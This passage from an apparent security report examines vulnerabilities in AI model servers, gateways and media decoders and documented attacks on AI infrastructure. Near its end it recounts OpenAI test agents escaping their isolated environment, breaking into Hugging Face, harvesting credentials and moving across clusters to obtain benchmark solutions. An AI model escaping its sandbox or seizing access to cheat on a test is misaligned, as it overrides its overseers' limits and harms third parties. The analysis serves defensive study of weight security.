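The llama.cpp flaw, CVE-2026-137567, is also in software for dividing a model between machines. This optional program, called the RPC server, lets one computer use another's processor and memory for part of the work. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write, in which a message makes the program write outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker who can connect to the server can crash it, and possibly run code on it, without logging in.

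VulnCheck disclosed the flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server on 26 November, two days after the release of build b12658, which fixes it. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported no known attacks and noted that this was the server's third critical flaw in about five weeks. VulnCheck had listed yet another in an earlier version, with a severity of 9.2. The project's documentation already described the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and told operators not to run it on an open network.

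llama.cpp's ordinary web server, which does take users' requests, has had flaws of its own. One reported by VulnCheck could allow remote code execution when the operator had turned on an optional idle mode. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* adds that an attacker would have to hit a narrow moment as the server went to sleep. Faisal describes another that could only hang the server and exhaust its memory. vLLM had a comparable flaw, in which one malformed request could crash the engine if the operator used it with LMCache's multiprocess mode. These cases suggest that the customer-facing side of model servers is far from clean, but their consequences or conditions were more limited than those of the internal flaws.

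### LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to send requests to models from many providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki and Cohen, 2026), written for Wiz, reports a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no authentication.

The researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for ways to do more with this access. They found that a feature that lets administrators add their own filtering code could also let an attacker run code as root. The attacker would normally need an administrator's key, but anyone could have used the feature this way on the gateways that had the default key or none. Another flaw made LiteLLM accept an invalid key at the endpoint that connects models to outside tools. Patches exist for both flaws, but attackers have already exploited the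 invalid-key flaw.

Gateway flaws are the easiest for outsiders to reach, because gateways are meant to accept requests from users. A LiteLLM gateway usually holds keys for calling other companies' models, which let a thief use a model at someone else's expense but not obtain the model itself. However, Shriki showed that a compromised gateway could expose credentials for the cloud environment around it. If that environment also held weights, the credentials could help an attacker reach them.

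| Flaw | Class | Interface needed | Precondition | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Access to the message link | No score given | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Old engine, model split across hosts | 8.0 | Old engine not fixed; off by default since 0.8.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Access to the message link | 9.3 | Message authentication |
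| Modular Max, CVE-2025-60455 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Experimental feature on | No score given | 25.6 |
| Triton, CVE-2025-23319, -23320 and -23334 | Information leak, missing check and memory corruption | Customer-facing | Access to the shared-memory feature | No score given | 25.07 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and -3060 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Optional features on | 9.8 each | 0.5.10 |
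| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Authentication bypass | Customer-facing | Access to the tool endpoint | No score given | Patched |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59821 | Code execution | Customer-facing gateway | Administrator access, or a default or missing key | No score given | Patched |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Unsafe deserialization | Internal | Multiprocess mode, reachable from other machines | 9.8 | 0.5.6 |
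| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Out-of-bounds write | Internal | Optional RPC server running | 9.3 | b12658 |

### What surveys of the flaws show

The table contains the flaws that attracted the most attention, so it can't show how common each class is. No one seems to have published a breakdown by class for model servers alone yet. The closest survey, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), covers 295 GitHub security advisories about software connected with language models, including applications as well as servers. Code injection appeared in 24 advisories (about 8%), and command injection and unsafe deserialization in 22 each (about 7%). The survey found no type of weakness unique to language models.

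Unsafe deserialization accounts for most of the flaws in the table, but only about 7% of those in the survey. Some of this difference must come from selection, because researchers who found the pattern once then looked for it elsewhere. But model servers may also be more prone to this flaw than a typical chatbot application, because they have to pass many objects between machines.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) lists all 21 catalogued flaws in Ollama's server. At least 12 are denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or stall the server but would not by themselves give anyone the weights. Eleven of those 12 have a CVSS severity score of 7.5 and the other has 8.2, because CVSS counts a complete loss of service as a serious harm.

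*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers relevant software, including vLLM, llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM, but it classifies bugs in general by symptom and cause, and most bugs are not security flaws.

### Why scores and exposure counts do not measure a laboratory's risk

The severity scores for flaws in internal links depend heavily on what the scorer assumes about the network. vLLM's old engine and SGLang's optional features had much the same flaw, but vLLM's score of 8.0 is for an attacker on a neighbouring network who already has some privileges, while SGLang's 9.8 is for an attacker with no privileges who can connect from anywhere. Orca Security warned that its score applied only when the affected feature was active. JFrog likewise gave LMCache's flaw 9.8 for a server that other machines could reach.

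If a laboratory keeps its internal links closed, a modest flaw in the program that opens customers' files could be more dangerous than a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in one of those links.

Counts of exposed servers are limited in a different way, because scans can pick up unrelated software and miss some servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language model services, which found that many had no authentication or encryption. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But Oligo searched for a greeting that any program using ZeroMQ sends, so many of the others may have been unrelated to AI. Shriki's 9.6% is more precise, although it covers only gateways that a scanner could find.

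These counts are good evidence that many operators fail to provide the trusted network that the software assumes. They are of little use for judging a frontier laboratory, whose model servers are presumably behind a gateway and therefore absent from the scans. Those servers may still be at risk because, as Faisal points out, internal networks are often broader than their operators realise, and an intruder anywhere on such a network may be able to reach a vulnerable link.

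For a laboratory with a closed network, most of the flaws in the table therefore matter more to premise 4 (moving from one machine to the weights) than to premise 2 (getting in). For example, an intruder who took over the API server could use its connection to the engine core. If the engine core accepted whatever arrived on that connection without checking it, putting the weights on a separate machine would protect them much less than the laboratory intended.

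## Flaws in handling images, audio and video

A gateway and a private network keep customers from reaching most of the flaws in model servers, but customers can still reach flaws in how the servers handle photographs and videos, because the company wants them to send those files.

### Why media files are riskier than text

The server has comparatively little to interpret in a text prompt, because splitting it into tokens mostly means looking up fragments in a fixed list.

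A compressed video file contains the information a decoder needs to rebuild the video, including the size of each frame, the length of each block of data and which earlier frames to reuse. The sender chooses all these values. Programmers often write decoders in C or C++ because decompression has to be fast, but neither language automatically stops a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. A decoder that uses a false value without checking it can therefore corrupt memory, much as llama.cpp's parser could when it opened a malicious GGUF file.

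Few companies write their own decoders. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers, that nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, an open-source library. According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines of C code and covers hundreds of formats. A service may advertise only two or three of those formats, but customers may be able to reach the other decoders too unless its programmers have switched them off.

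Unlike the flaws in vLLM or SGLang, this gives some support to premise 3 (that the stacks of frontier laboratories share the published flaws). A laboratory could easily have written its own model server, but it is much less likely to have written its own video decoding software.

### The video flaw in vLLM

The clearest published case is CVE-2026-22778, which became public on 2 February 2026 and has a severity score of 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes two weaknesses in vLLM that together let an outsider run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video.

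When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that contained an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random locations each time the program starts, so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where the data is. According to NVD, the leaked address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

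The other weakness was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that is common in digital cinema but that few customers would upload. A malicious file could make the decoder write past the end of a block of memory. Without the leaked address, an attacker could probably only have crashed the server.

An API key did not protect the operator, because vLLM could process the malicious input before checking the key. Only servers that offered a video model were vulnerable, and version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

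The score of 9.8 applies to a server that anyone can connect to. A laboratory's gateway would block people without an account, but accounts are cheap, and a gateway that forwarded videos without opening them would have let the malicious one through. The attacker therefore did not first have to plant a file in the company's pipeline or gain a foothold on its network, which makes CVE-2026-22778 better evidence for premise 2 than the flaws in model files and internal links.

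The attacker's commands would run in vLLM's API server, which doesn't hold the weights but may share a computer with the workers that do.

### How slowly the repair spread

Part of this flaw was public almost five months before the vLLM disclosure. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the memory error to FFmpeg, where it had a separate CVE entry. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), Google published that entry on 9 September 2025 and warned of possible remote code execution in FFmpeg versions before 8.0. Until the vLLM disclosure, an operator who followed only vLLM's announcements would not have known that the server contained a vulnerable decoder.

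A fix to a library reaches users only when someone builds it into the products that contain the library. In October 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) still listed the newest Ubuntu release as vulnerable. Ubuntu's developers had decided not to fix three older releases because the change would be too intrusive. NVD's record shows that Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, was still adding fixed versions on 29 June 2026.

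RAND expects a company at SL3 to install critical updates on production systems within seven days and to keep an inventory of all its software. The inventory may matter more here, because a company can't update a decoder it doesn't know it has, and the decoder may be nested several layers down in other libraries. A well-staffed laboratory could rebuild the component on its own as soon as FFmpeg's developers publish a fix. The break-in at LastPass showed that not every company keeps up with updates.

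### What attackers can gain from each class of flaw

Memory errors in decoders are the most dangerous class for weights, because they can lead to code execution on the serving machine.

Another class of flaw is server-side request forgery. Many services let customers send a web address in place of a file, and a server inside the company's network then fetches the file. If the server doesn't restrict which addresses it will fetch, a customer can make it send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't contact directly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) describes such a flaw in vLLM's media loader.

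The restriction that vLLM applied to these addresses was also flawed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that vLLM used two different libraries to interpret an address, and they could identify different computers from it. An address could therefore pass the check and still lead to a forbidden machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) lists the fix as version 0.14.1, which also repaired the video flaw.

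This kind of flaw doesn't let the attacker run code on the server, so it threatens the weights only indirectly. But it undermines the private network that so many internal connections rely on. How much the attacker gains depends on what the internal systems will do for any machine that sends them a request. Attackers have already exploited a flaw of this class in LMDeploy. A company could avoid the problem by accepting only uploaded files, or by fetching links on a machine that cannot reach internal systems.

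Flaws in the last class exhaust the server's memory. A small compressed file can expand into an enormous image, so image libraries normally limit how many pixels they unpack. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes CVE-2026-116177, in which vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL models changed that limit for the whole program. An outsider could then send an image that used up the server's memory and brought the service down.

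Ferris reported the flaw on 26 October 2026 and wrote that vLLM had patched it that week. The patch must be older, because Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) already mentioned the later version 0.26.0 on 17 August. Operators who update promptly probably had the fix about two months before Ferris's report.

Similar flaws have appeared in audio and video handling. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646 Detail*, some versions of vLLM read an entire audio upload into memory before checking its size against the limit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* describes another memory exhaustion flaw, in video input, for which Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards.

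These flaws can be expensive because, as Ferris points out, GPU servers are costly to restart. They don't help anyone steal weights, because a server that has run out of memory sends nothing to the attacker.

| Flaw in vLLM | Class | Severity | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | Memory error in a decoder, plus an information leak | 9.8 | Run commands on the server | 0.14.1 |
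| CVE-2026-24779 | Fetching internal addresses | 7.1 | Send requests to internal systems | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-116177 | Memory exhaustion | 7.5 | Crash the server | 0.25.0 |

The crash has a higher severity score than the flaw that lets an attacker reach the internal network. A laboratory that repaired flaws in order of severity would therefore fix the crash first, even though the network flaw is the greater threat to its weights.

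### Rare accidents or a steady supply

Phones and browsers have been decoding media from untrusted sources for much longer than model servers have, and their history suggests that decoder flaws are a recurring problem. In 2015, researchers disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library, some of which an attacker could trigger by sending a phone a multimedia message. In 2023, Google fixed a memory error in libwebp, a library for decoding WebP images, that attackers were already exploiting. Many browsers and other applications contained their own copies of libwebp, and each needed a separate update.

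FFmpeg is a better test than either because people have searched it so thoroughly for flaws. Google (2014) reported that it had been fuzzing the library continuously for two years, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed files and watching for crashes. More than a decade later, FFmpeg still contained the memory error behind the vLLM flaw.

AI systems have since found many more. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Google's two years of testing missed it, as did every later fuzzer and human reviewer.

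The H.264 flaw was not very dangerous, because it let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place in memory, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model also found flaws in the decoders for H.265, AV1 and other formats. The search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the other flaws by version 8.1, and many more were still going through private disclosure.

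Anthropic has published short notices of some of the model's findings. Two of them, *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* and *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, concern memory errors that outside security firms rated high severity. The model had proposed rating the second error "critical".

Other teams have had similar results. HEAL Security reports that Google's Big Sleep team had earlier disclosed 13 flaws in FFmpeg. After the work by Google and Anthropic, the security firm Depthfirst ran its own AI agent on the library and found 21 previously unknown flaws for about $1,000. The first two searches were therefore far from complete.

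Attackers may not need the most advanced model, either. The security blogger tosanjay writes that several teams found the H.264 flaw with their own AI tools soon after Anthropic's post, without access to Mythos Preview. But the flaw's existence and rough location were public by then, which weakens this evidence.

These searches are cheap for RAND's better-funded attackers. The $10,000 that Anthropic spent is 1% of what a crime syndicate at SL3 can spend, though it is the entire budget of an SL2 attacker.

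Taking over a server is much harder than finding a memory error. Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one run on each. The model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and gained full control of the program in ten cases, all on fully patched software. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, never gained full control. Most flaws in such code are evidently hard to exploit, although a determined attacker would make more than one attempt.

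The number of old flaws should fall as developers fix those the audits find. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, but they warn that attackers might have the advantage in the short term. The short term matters most for serving stacks because laboratories are accepting video now. A laboratory would be imprudent to assume that its decoders have no exploitable flaws, even if they have no published ones.

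### RAND's text-only suggestion

RAND's text-only interface would remove all of these decoders, but RAND does not require it. At SL3, every interface to the weights must satisfy at least one of a few approved constraints. One is that the company's security team has certified the interface as "difficult to abuse for the purpose of extracting the full weights", and RAND gives the text-only interface as an example of how to earn that certification.

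RAND was mainly concerned about people copying the weights through the interface, for example with code that reads them out one at a time. RAND's suggestion would also have stopped CVE-2026-22778, and it would remove any need to fetch customers' media from web addresses. It would not end memory exhaustion, since the flaw in Lutra Security's notice let customers overload a server just by sending lists of token numbers.

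The obvious objection is that refusing photographs, recordings and video is not commercially viable, because the laboratory would lose customers to a rival.

This objection is right about the products but overstates what RAND asks for. RAND lets the security team add other constraints, and its rule doesn't prevent a team from certifying an interface that accepts images. Doing so honestly would be difficult, because reviewers would have to vouch for a large body of decoding code in which three AI searches in a row found new flaws.

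Two other SL3 measures apply more directly to decoders. One is that code that accesses the weights should use as little external code as possible, and only code that is well established and highly trusted. The other is that machines that store weights should not also run less secure applications. FFmpeg is well established, but its 1.5 million lines are hard to call minimal. A company that ran FFmpeg on the same machines as its weights would have trouble meeting these measures, whatever inputs its interface accepted.

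At SL4, RAND wants all traffic to pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only simple requests to the model. A general-purpose video decoder could not run on this hardware, so the company would have to decode video elsewhere.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further for the most sensitive uses, proposing purpose-built centres at SL5 with minimal features, fixed software and one-way data links. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions limit the centres' general usefulness, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The recommendation doesn't cover ordinary commercial services, which have to protect their weights while still accepting media.

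### Decoding on machines without weights

The best reply to the commercial objection is that a company can accept media but decode it on a machine that doesn't hold the weights. That machine converts each file into a plain grid of numbers and sends only the grid to the machine that runs the model. An attacker who took over the decoder with a malicious video would find no weights there to steal, but could still read other customers' files as they arrived or change the model's input.

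This separation works only if the connection between the two machines is simple. The receiving machine should check that it gets only arrays of numbers with the expected dimensions, rather than unpickling whatever arrives, as several model servers did. The decoding machine should hold no credentials for the company's weight storage. A sandbox or a decoder written in a memory-safe language would make the decoding machine harder to take over, but the separation is useful even if those defenses fail.

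Decoding on a separate machine uses more bandwidth, because decoded video is far larger than the compressed file. One minute of full HD video, sampled at one frame per second, is about 370 megabytes of raw pixels. The decoding machine can shrink the frames before sending them, and models often don't need full resolution, so the engineering expense seems affordable for a frontier laboratory.

Existing software only partly isolates media processing from model weights. NVIDIA's Dynamo has a separate image worker, but that worker also runs the part of the model that converts pixels into internal numbers, so it holds a small share of the weights. Dynamo separates only images, so it would not keep a malicious video, the kind of file involved in CVE-2026-22778, away from the main weights.

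## Attacks on AI infrastructure so far

Researchers, rather than victims, reported most of the published flaws in model servers and decoders. A flaw may be of little use to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, thought the old H.264 error in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack. Even when researchers show that a flaw is exploitable, as Wiz did with Triton, criminals may never use it. Attacks on working systems are better evidence of which flaws attackers use and what they take. In the cases below, they mostly took computing power and credentials.

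### ShadowRay

The first known attack campaign against AI workloads targeted Ray, cluster software whose dashboard has no login. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the affected sectors. The attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022, a flaw that allows remote code execution on Ray servers that outsiders can reach. Ray's developers, who expect operators to block outside access, dispute that it is a flaw and have not patched it.

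The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and stole secrets and data. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, reported that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo noticed it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. By the time of the report, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Some of these servers were decoys, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

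These attackers mainly wanted computing power. They mined cryptocurrency and shut down rival groups' mining programs on the same machines. They limited their own use to about 60% of capacity so that the owners would not notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden miner was using them. Another compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also stole database credentials and used some of the machines to flood websites with traffic.

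Lumelsky and Elbaz also found companies' own model files on some of the compromised machines, and one server had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. They write that attackers could have stolen such files, but they do not show that anyone did. Their findings give some support to premise 4, because intruders who could run code on an AI cluster could also have reached weights. But the owners had left these clusters open to the internet, and a frontier laboratory presumably guards its weights better.

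### An attempt on a model server

LMDeploy, a model server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has to answer customer requests, unlike Ray, which distributes work across a cluster. Like vLLM's media loader, LMDeploy had a server-side request forgery flaw. It did not check the image URLs that customers sent.

GitHub listed the LMDeploy flaw on its main advisory page on 21 April 2026. Someone tried to exploit it 12 hours and 31 minutes later, according to *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) by Sysdig, a cloud security company. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time and thinks the attacker worked from the advisory, which named the affected file and described the missing check.

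The 12-hour figure depends on the starting point. LMDeploy's project page had carried an advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attempt. Sysdig did not count that time because only people watching that project would have seen the advisory. On the other hand, Sysdig could only record attempts on its own machines, so somebody may have attacked another server sooner.

The server was a honeypot, a decoy Sysdig set up to attract attacks, so the attacker got nothing of value. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials, looked for databases and administrative services behind the server, and tested whether it could contact an outside address. They also tried a command that disconnects machines sharing the work of running a model, which could have disrupted the service.

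This report identifies no real victim, but it does show an attacker using the interface meant for customers and going for credentials first. Sysdig notes that GPU machines running this kind of software often have permission to read stored model files and training data. On a real server, the credentials could therefore have led to weights, though the attacker may have had no particular interest in them.

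### Keys from gateways

Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three AI systems, including a LiteLLM gateway. The intruders in the gateway collected keys for outside model providers and the password for the gateway's database, then used the password to copy more keys and settings. They also installed mining software and set up a way to regain access.

The other two systems ran RAGFlow, which finds documents for a language model to use, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The intruders altered RAGFlow to capture new provider keys as users entered them. On the Kestra system, they installed a miner and searched neighbouring programs for secrets. In these cases, Microsoft describes thefts of credentials, data and computing power, but not of model weights.

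Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found much the same aims among attackers who broke into its honeypots. Some asked a LiteLLM gateway which model was behind it. The answer would help them decide whether to steal the key or use the model at the owner's expense. In the same sessions, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored on disk. They must have known LiteLLM's internals well or had a tool written by someone who did.

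Weights are also readable in a running program's memory, so that technique is a little worrying. But copying a terabyte of weights unnoticed is harder than stealing a key, which is a short string of characters that an intruder can send out in one message.

Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks on LiteLLM. If they are right, organised criminals, as well as people who want to run cryptocurrency miners, are now interested in AI gateways.

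### The Hugging Face intrusion

Much more is known about an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the victim and the company responsible published detailed accounts. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, which anyone can upload. Programs called workers process the datasets according to a configuration that the uploader can write.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of these workers. The intruder was a system of AI agents acting without a human operator at each step. It then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

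The disclosure described two flaws that let a dataset run code. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline that corrected part of this. One flaw only made the worker return the contents of its own files, but those included secret keys and the worker's source code. The other was a template injection, in which the worker ran text in the dataset's configuration as instructions.

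The agents first tried to make the worker fetch cloud credentials from an internal address, much as the attacker on LMDeploy did. According to the security company Elastic, this failed because Hugging Face limited the addresses its dataset software could contact. The agents then turned to the local files of the worker, which had other flaws and held secrets of its own.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the fullest list of what the agents reached. They ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They had administrator-level access to one connected cluster and started a program with high privileges in another. They went from running code on a single worker to having this kind of access across several clusters in less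 than 13 hours.

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached a product. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean.

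An AI system that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. The company first tried to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. The later timeline gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including some on an outside machine that the agents used as a base.

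On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and broke in to get them. OpenAI had not intended the escape or the break-in. In its technical report, it attributes most of the activity to the research model, which it had never planned to release.

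### What the Hugging Face case shows

The agents got in through data processing, not model serving. The worker read datasets, and its configurable loader gave outsiders unusually broad influence over how it read them. A chat service doesn't normally let customers write instructions for how it opens the photos they upload. The case is therefore not an example of a customer's request compromising a model server, and Hugging Face is not a frontier laboratory.

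Much like an API server that opens the photograph of the circuit board, the worker nonetheless had to interpret a stranger's file while running inside the company's production network. The flaws would have mattered much less if the worker had held no useful secrets and had been unable to reach the rest of the cluster. The same restrictions would make flaws in a separate machine for decoding media matter much less.

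This is good evidence for the part of premise 4 about lateral movement, but weaker evidence about exfiltration. The agents did download a private 731-megabyte file, but a one-terabyte model is more than a thousand times larger, and transferring it should be easier to notice.

The short list of customer files is also only limited reassurance. The agents were looking for test solutions, so the list may reflect that goal more than the limits of their access. An attacker with the same access who wanted private models might have taken those instead.

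### What an absence of known thefts shows

None of the attacks described here is known to have led to the theft of a frontier laboratory's weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would be likely to become public.

If each theft independently has the same chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For three thefts, that is about 51% if *p* is 20%, and less than 1% if *p* is 80%. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so these figures are only illustrative.

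The public record may undercount thefts of model weights, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and the owner doesn't find anything missing. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to notice, since it uses up processors that somebody is paying for, yet some victims of the first ShadowRay campaign did not get rid of the intruders for months. The record therefore probably overrepresents miners relative to intruders who copied a file and left.

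OpenAI's experience is more informative because it is a frontier laboratory. Its monitoring raised alerts about related agent activity in its research environment on 27 June and 5 July. Staff investigated both times and took a compromised service offline after the second alert, but the company did not see the larger pattern. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

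Those agents were also not especially careful. Elastic reports that they repeated steps that had already worked and left encryption keys behind. A patient human team would presumably leave less evidence for defenders to find. Hugging Face did detect and stop the agents within days, so slow detection isn't inevitable.

A company that detects a theft may also keep quiet about it. Hugging Face had a practical reason to tell its users, whom it advised to replace their access keys as a precaution. If only weights were stolen, customers might have nothing to replace. The company would then have one less reason to tell them, and disclosure would still bring embarrassment and commercial damage.

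The chance of discovery also depends on what the thief wants. Someone who publishes the weights reveals the theft, and someone who demands a ransom at least alerts the company. The public learned of the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model because the files appeared online. A government or competitor that wants to study or run the model has good reason to keep the theft secret.

An absence of known thefts would be some evidence that criminals do not regularly steal frontier weights through serving stacks to sell or publish them, because some of those thefts would probably have surfaced by now. It would be very weak evidence against one or two quiet thefts by a state. It also would not show that criminals are unable to steal weights this way, since they may find cryptocurrency mining and stolen keys easier to turn into money.

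## Whether the public record applies to frontier laboratories

Frontier laboratories mostly keep the code that serves their main models private, so outsiders have to judge premise 3 (that those stacks share the published flaws) from indirect evidence. A laboratory might run a component with a published flaw, or its programmers might have made the same mistake in their own code, for example by unpickling messages from any sender. Its stack might also have serious flaws that nobody has published. An attacker could use any of these flaws, but the public record is direct evidence only about components that the laboratory runs.

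### Why a laboratory's stack may be safer

A company that answers millions of requests has good reasons to write its own model server. A small saving in GPU time is worth a lot of money at that scale, and a program like vLLM supports many models and options the company will never use. Leaving out that support also removes code in which researchers have found flaws. A server that loads only one company's models needs no GGUF parser, no special code for Nemotron-VL and no setting for trusting remote code.

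Seven of the ten model server entries tabulated earlier require access to an internal link, which a laboratory can keep private through its network design. Customers also have to log in and usually provide a payment method, so someone who probes the service leaves a trail and may lose the account. Laboratories employ security teams that can patch within days, while some servers found in public scans may have nobody maintaining them.

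The effects of these barriers multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a published flaw works against a laboratory only if the laboratory runs the component, lets the attacker reach it and hasn't patched it yet. If the conditions are independent and each has a 20% chance of holding, the flaw works 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A severity score of 9.8 doesn't prove that a laboratory is in danger, because the score doesn't measure whether any of these conditions holds there.

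If the public record contained 100 independent flaws, each with a 0.8% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 55%. Real flaws are not independent, because a laboratory that doesn't run vLLM is safe from every flaw specific to vLLM. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on which components laboratories share with everyone else.

### What laboratories share with everyone else

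Some components, such as video decoders and GPU drivers, are hard to avoid. A laboratory that uses NVIDIA's GPUs normally uses NVIDIA's drivers too. Laboratories also use some of the same frameworks as other developers. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, although that announcement is now old and concerned research.

Anthropic's (2026) public history of its safety policy includes security plans from October 2024. The company planned to inventory all its software, scan every third-party package and require a record of where each package came from. A company makes such plans because it depends on a lot of outside code. The same measures should help it patch published flaws quickly, which is a reason to doubt that the public record applies to frontier laboratories. But they do much less about flaws that nobody has reported.

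Selling models through partners creates more places for mistakes, because each arrangement needs its own network rules, credentials and updates. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. These arrangements also change. Anthropic was building up its own data centres in October 2026, so it added data-centre security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

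Private code also gets less outside review. Researchers can read vLLM's code and have reported many flaws that the maintainers then fixed. Nobody outside a laboratory can do this for its private model server, so the lack of published flaws in it may only mean that few people have looked. Skilled staff don't reliably prevent such flaws either, since the ShadowMQ pattern appeared in software from Meta and NVIDIA.

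AI now writes much of this private code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. This might reduce careless mistakes, or it might produce more code than anyone can review properly, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

### The 2023 data leak at OpenAI

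One flaw in a laboratory's production systems is well documented because customers noticed it. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to Redis, a fast store for temporary data.

OpenAI kept user information in Redis so that its server didn't have to check the main database for every request. The library that connected the server to Redis kept a pool of open connections and reused each one when a request was finished. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the connection could go back into the pool with the reply still waiting. The next request on that connection could then receive another user's data. Usually this caused an error, but the server accepted the data if it was of the expected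 type. On 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that caused a spike in cancelled requests, and the fault began to affect customers.

The bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of payment cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI did not report any exposure of model weights. The bug did not let anyone run code, and OpenAI described it as an accident rather than an attack.

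The leak is therefore weak evidence about theft of weights, but better evidence that a flaw in a shared library can expose data even when systems are private and users must log in. The cache sat behind OpenAI's own server, and the people who saw the data were ordinary logged-in users. The library was also an important dependency, since OpenAI wrote that it could not have scaled ChatGPT without Redis. OpenAI has had more than three years to improve its systems since then. Early on, it added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it, which should also help against similar bugs in other libraries.

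### What laboratories say they can stop

Laboratories' own security targets are also relevant, because a company that expected to stop every attacker would probably say so.

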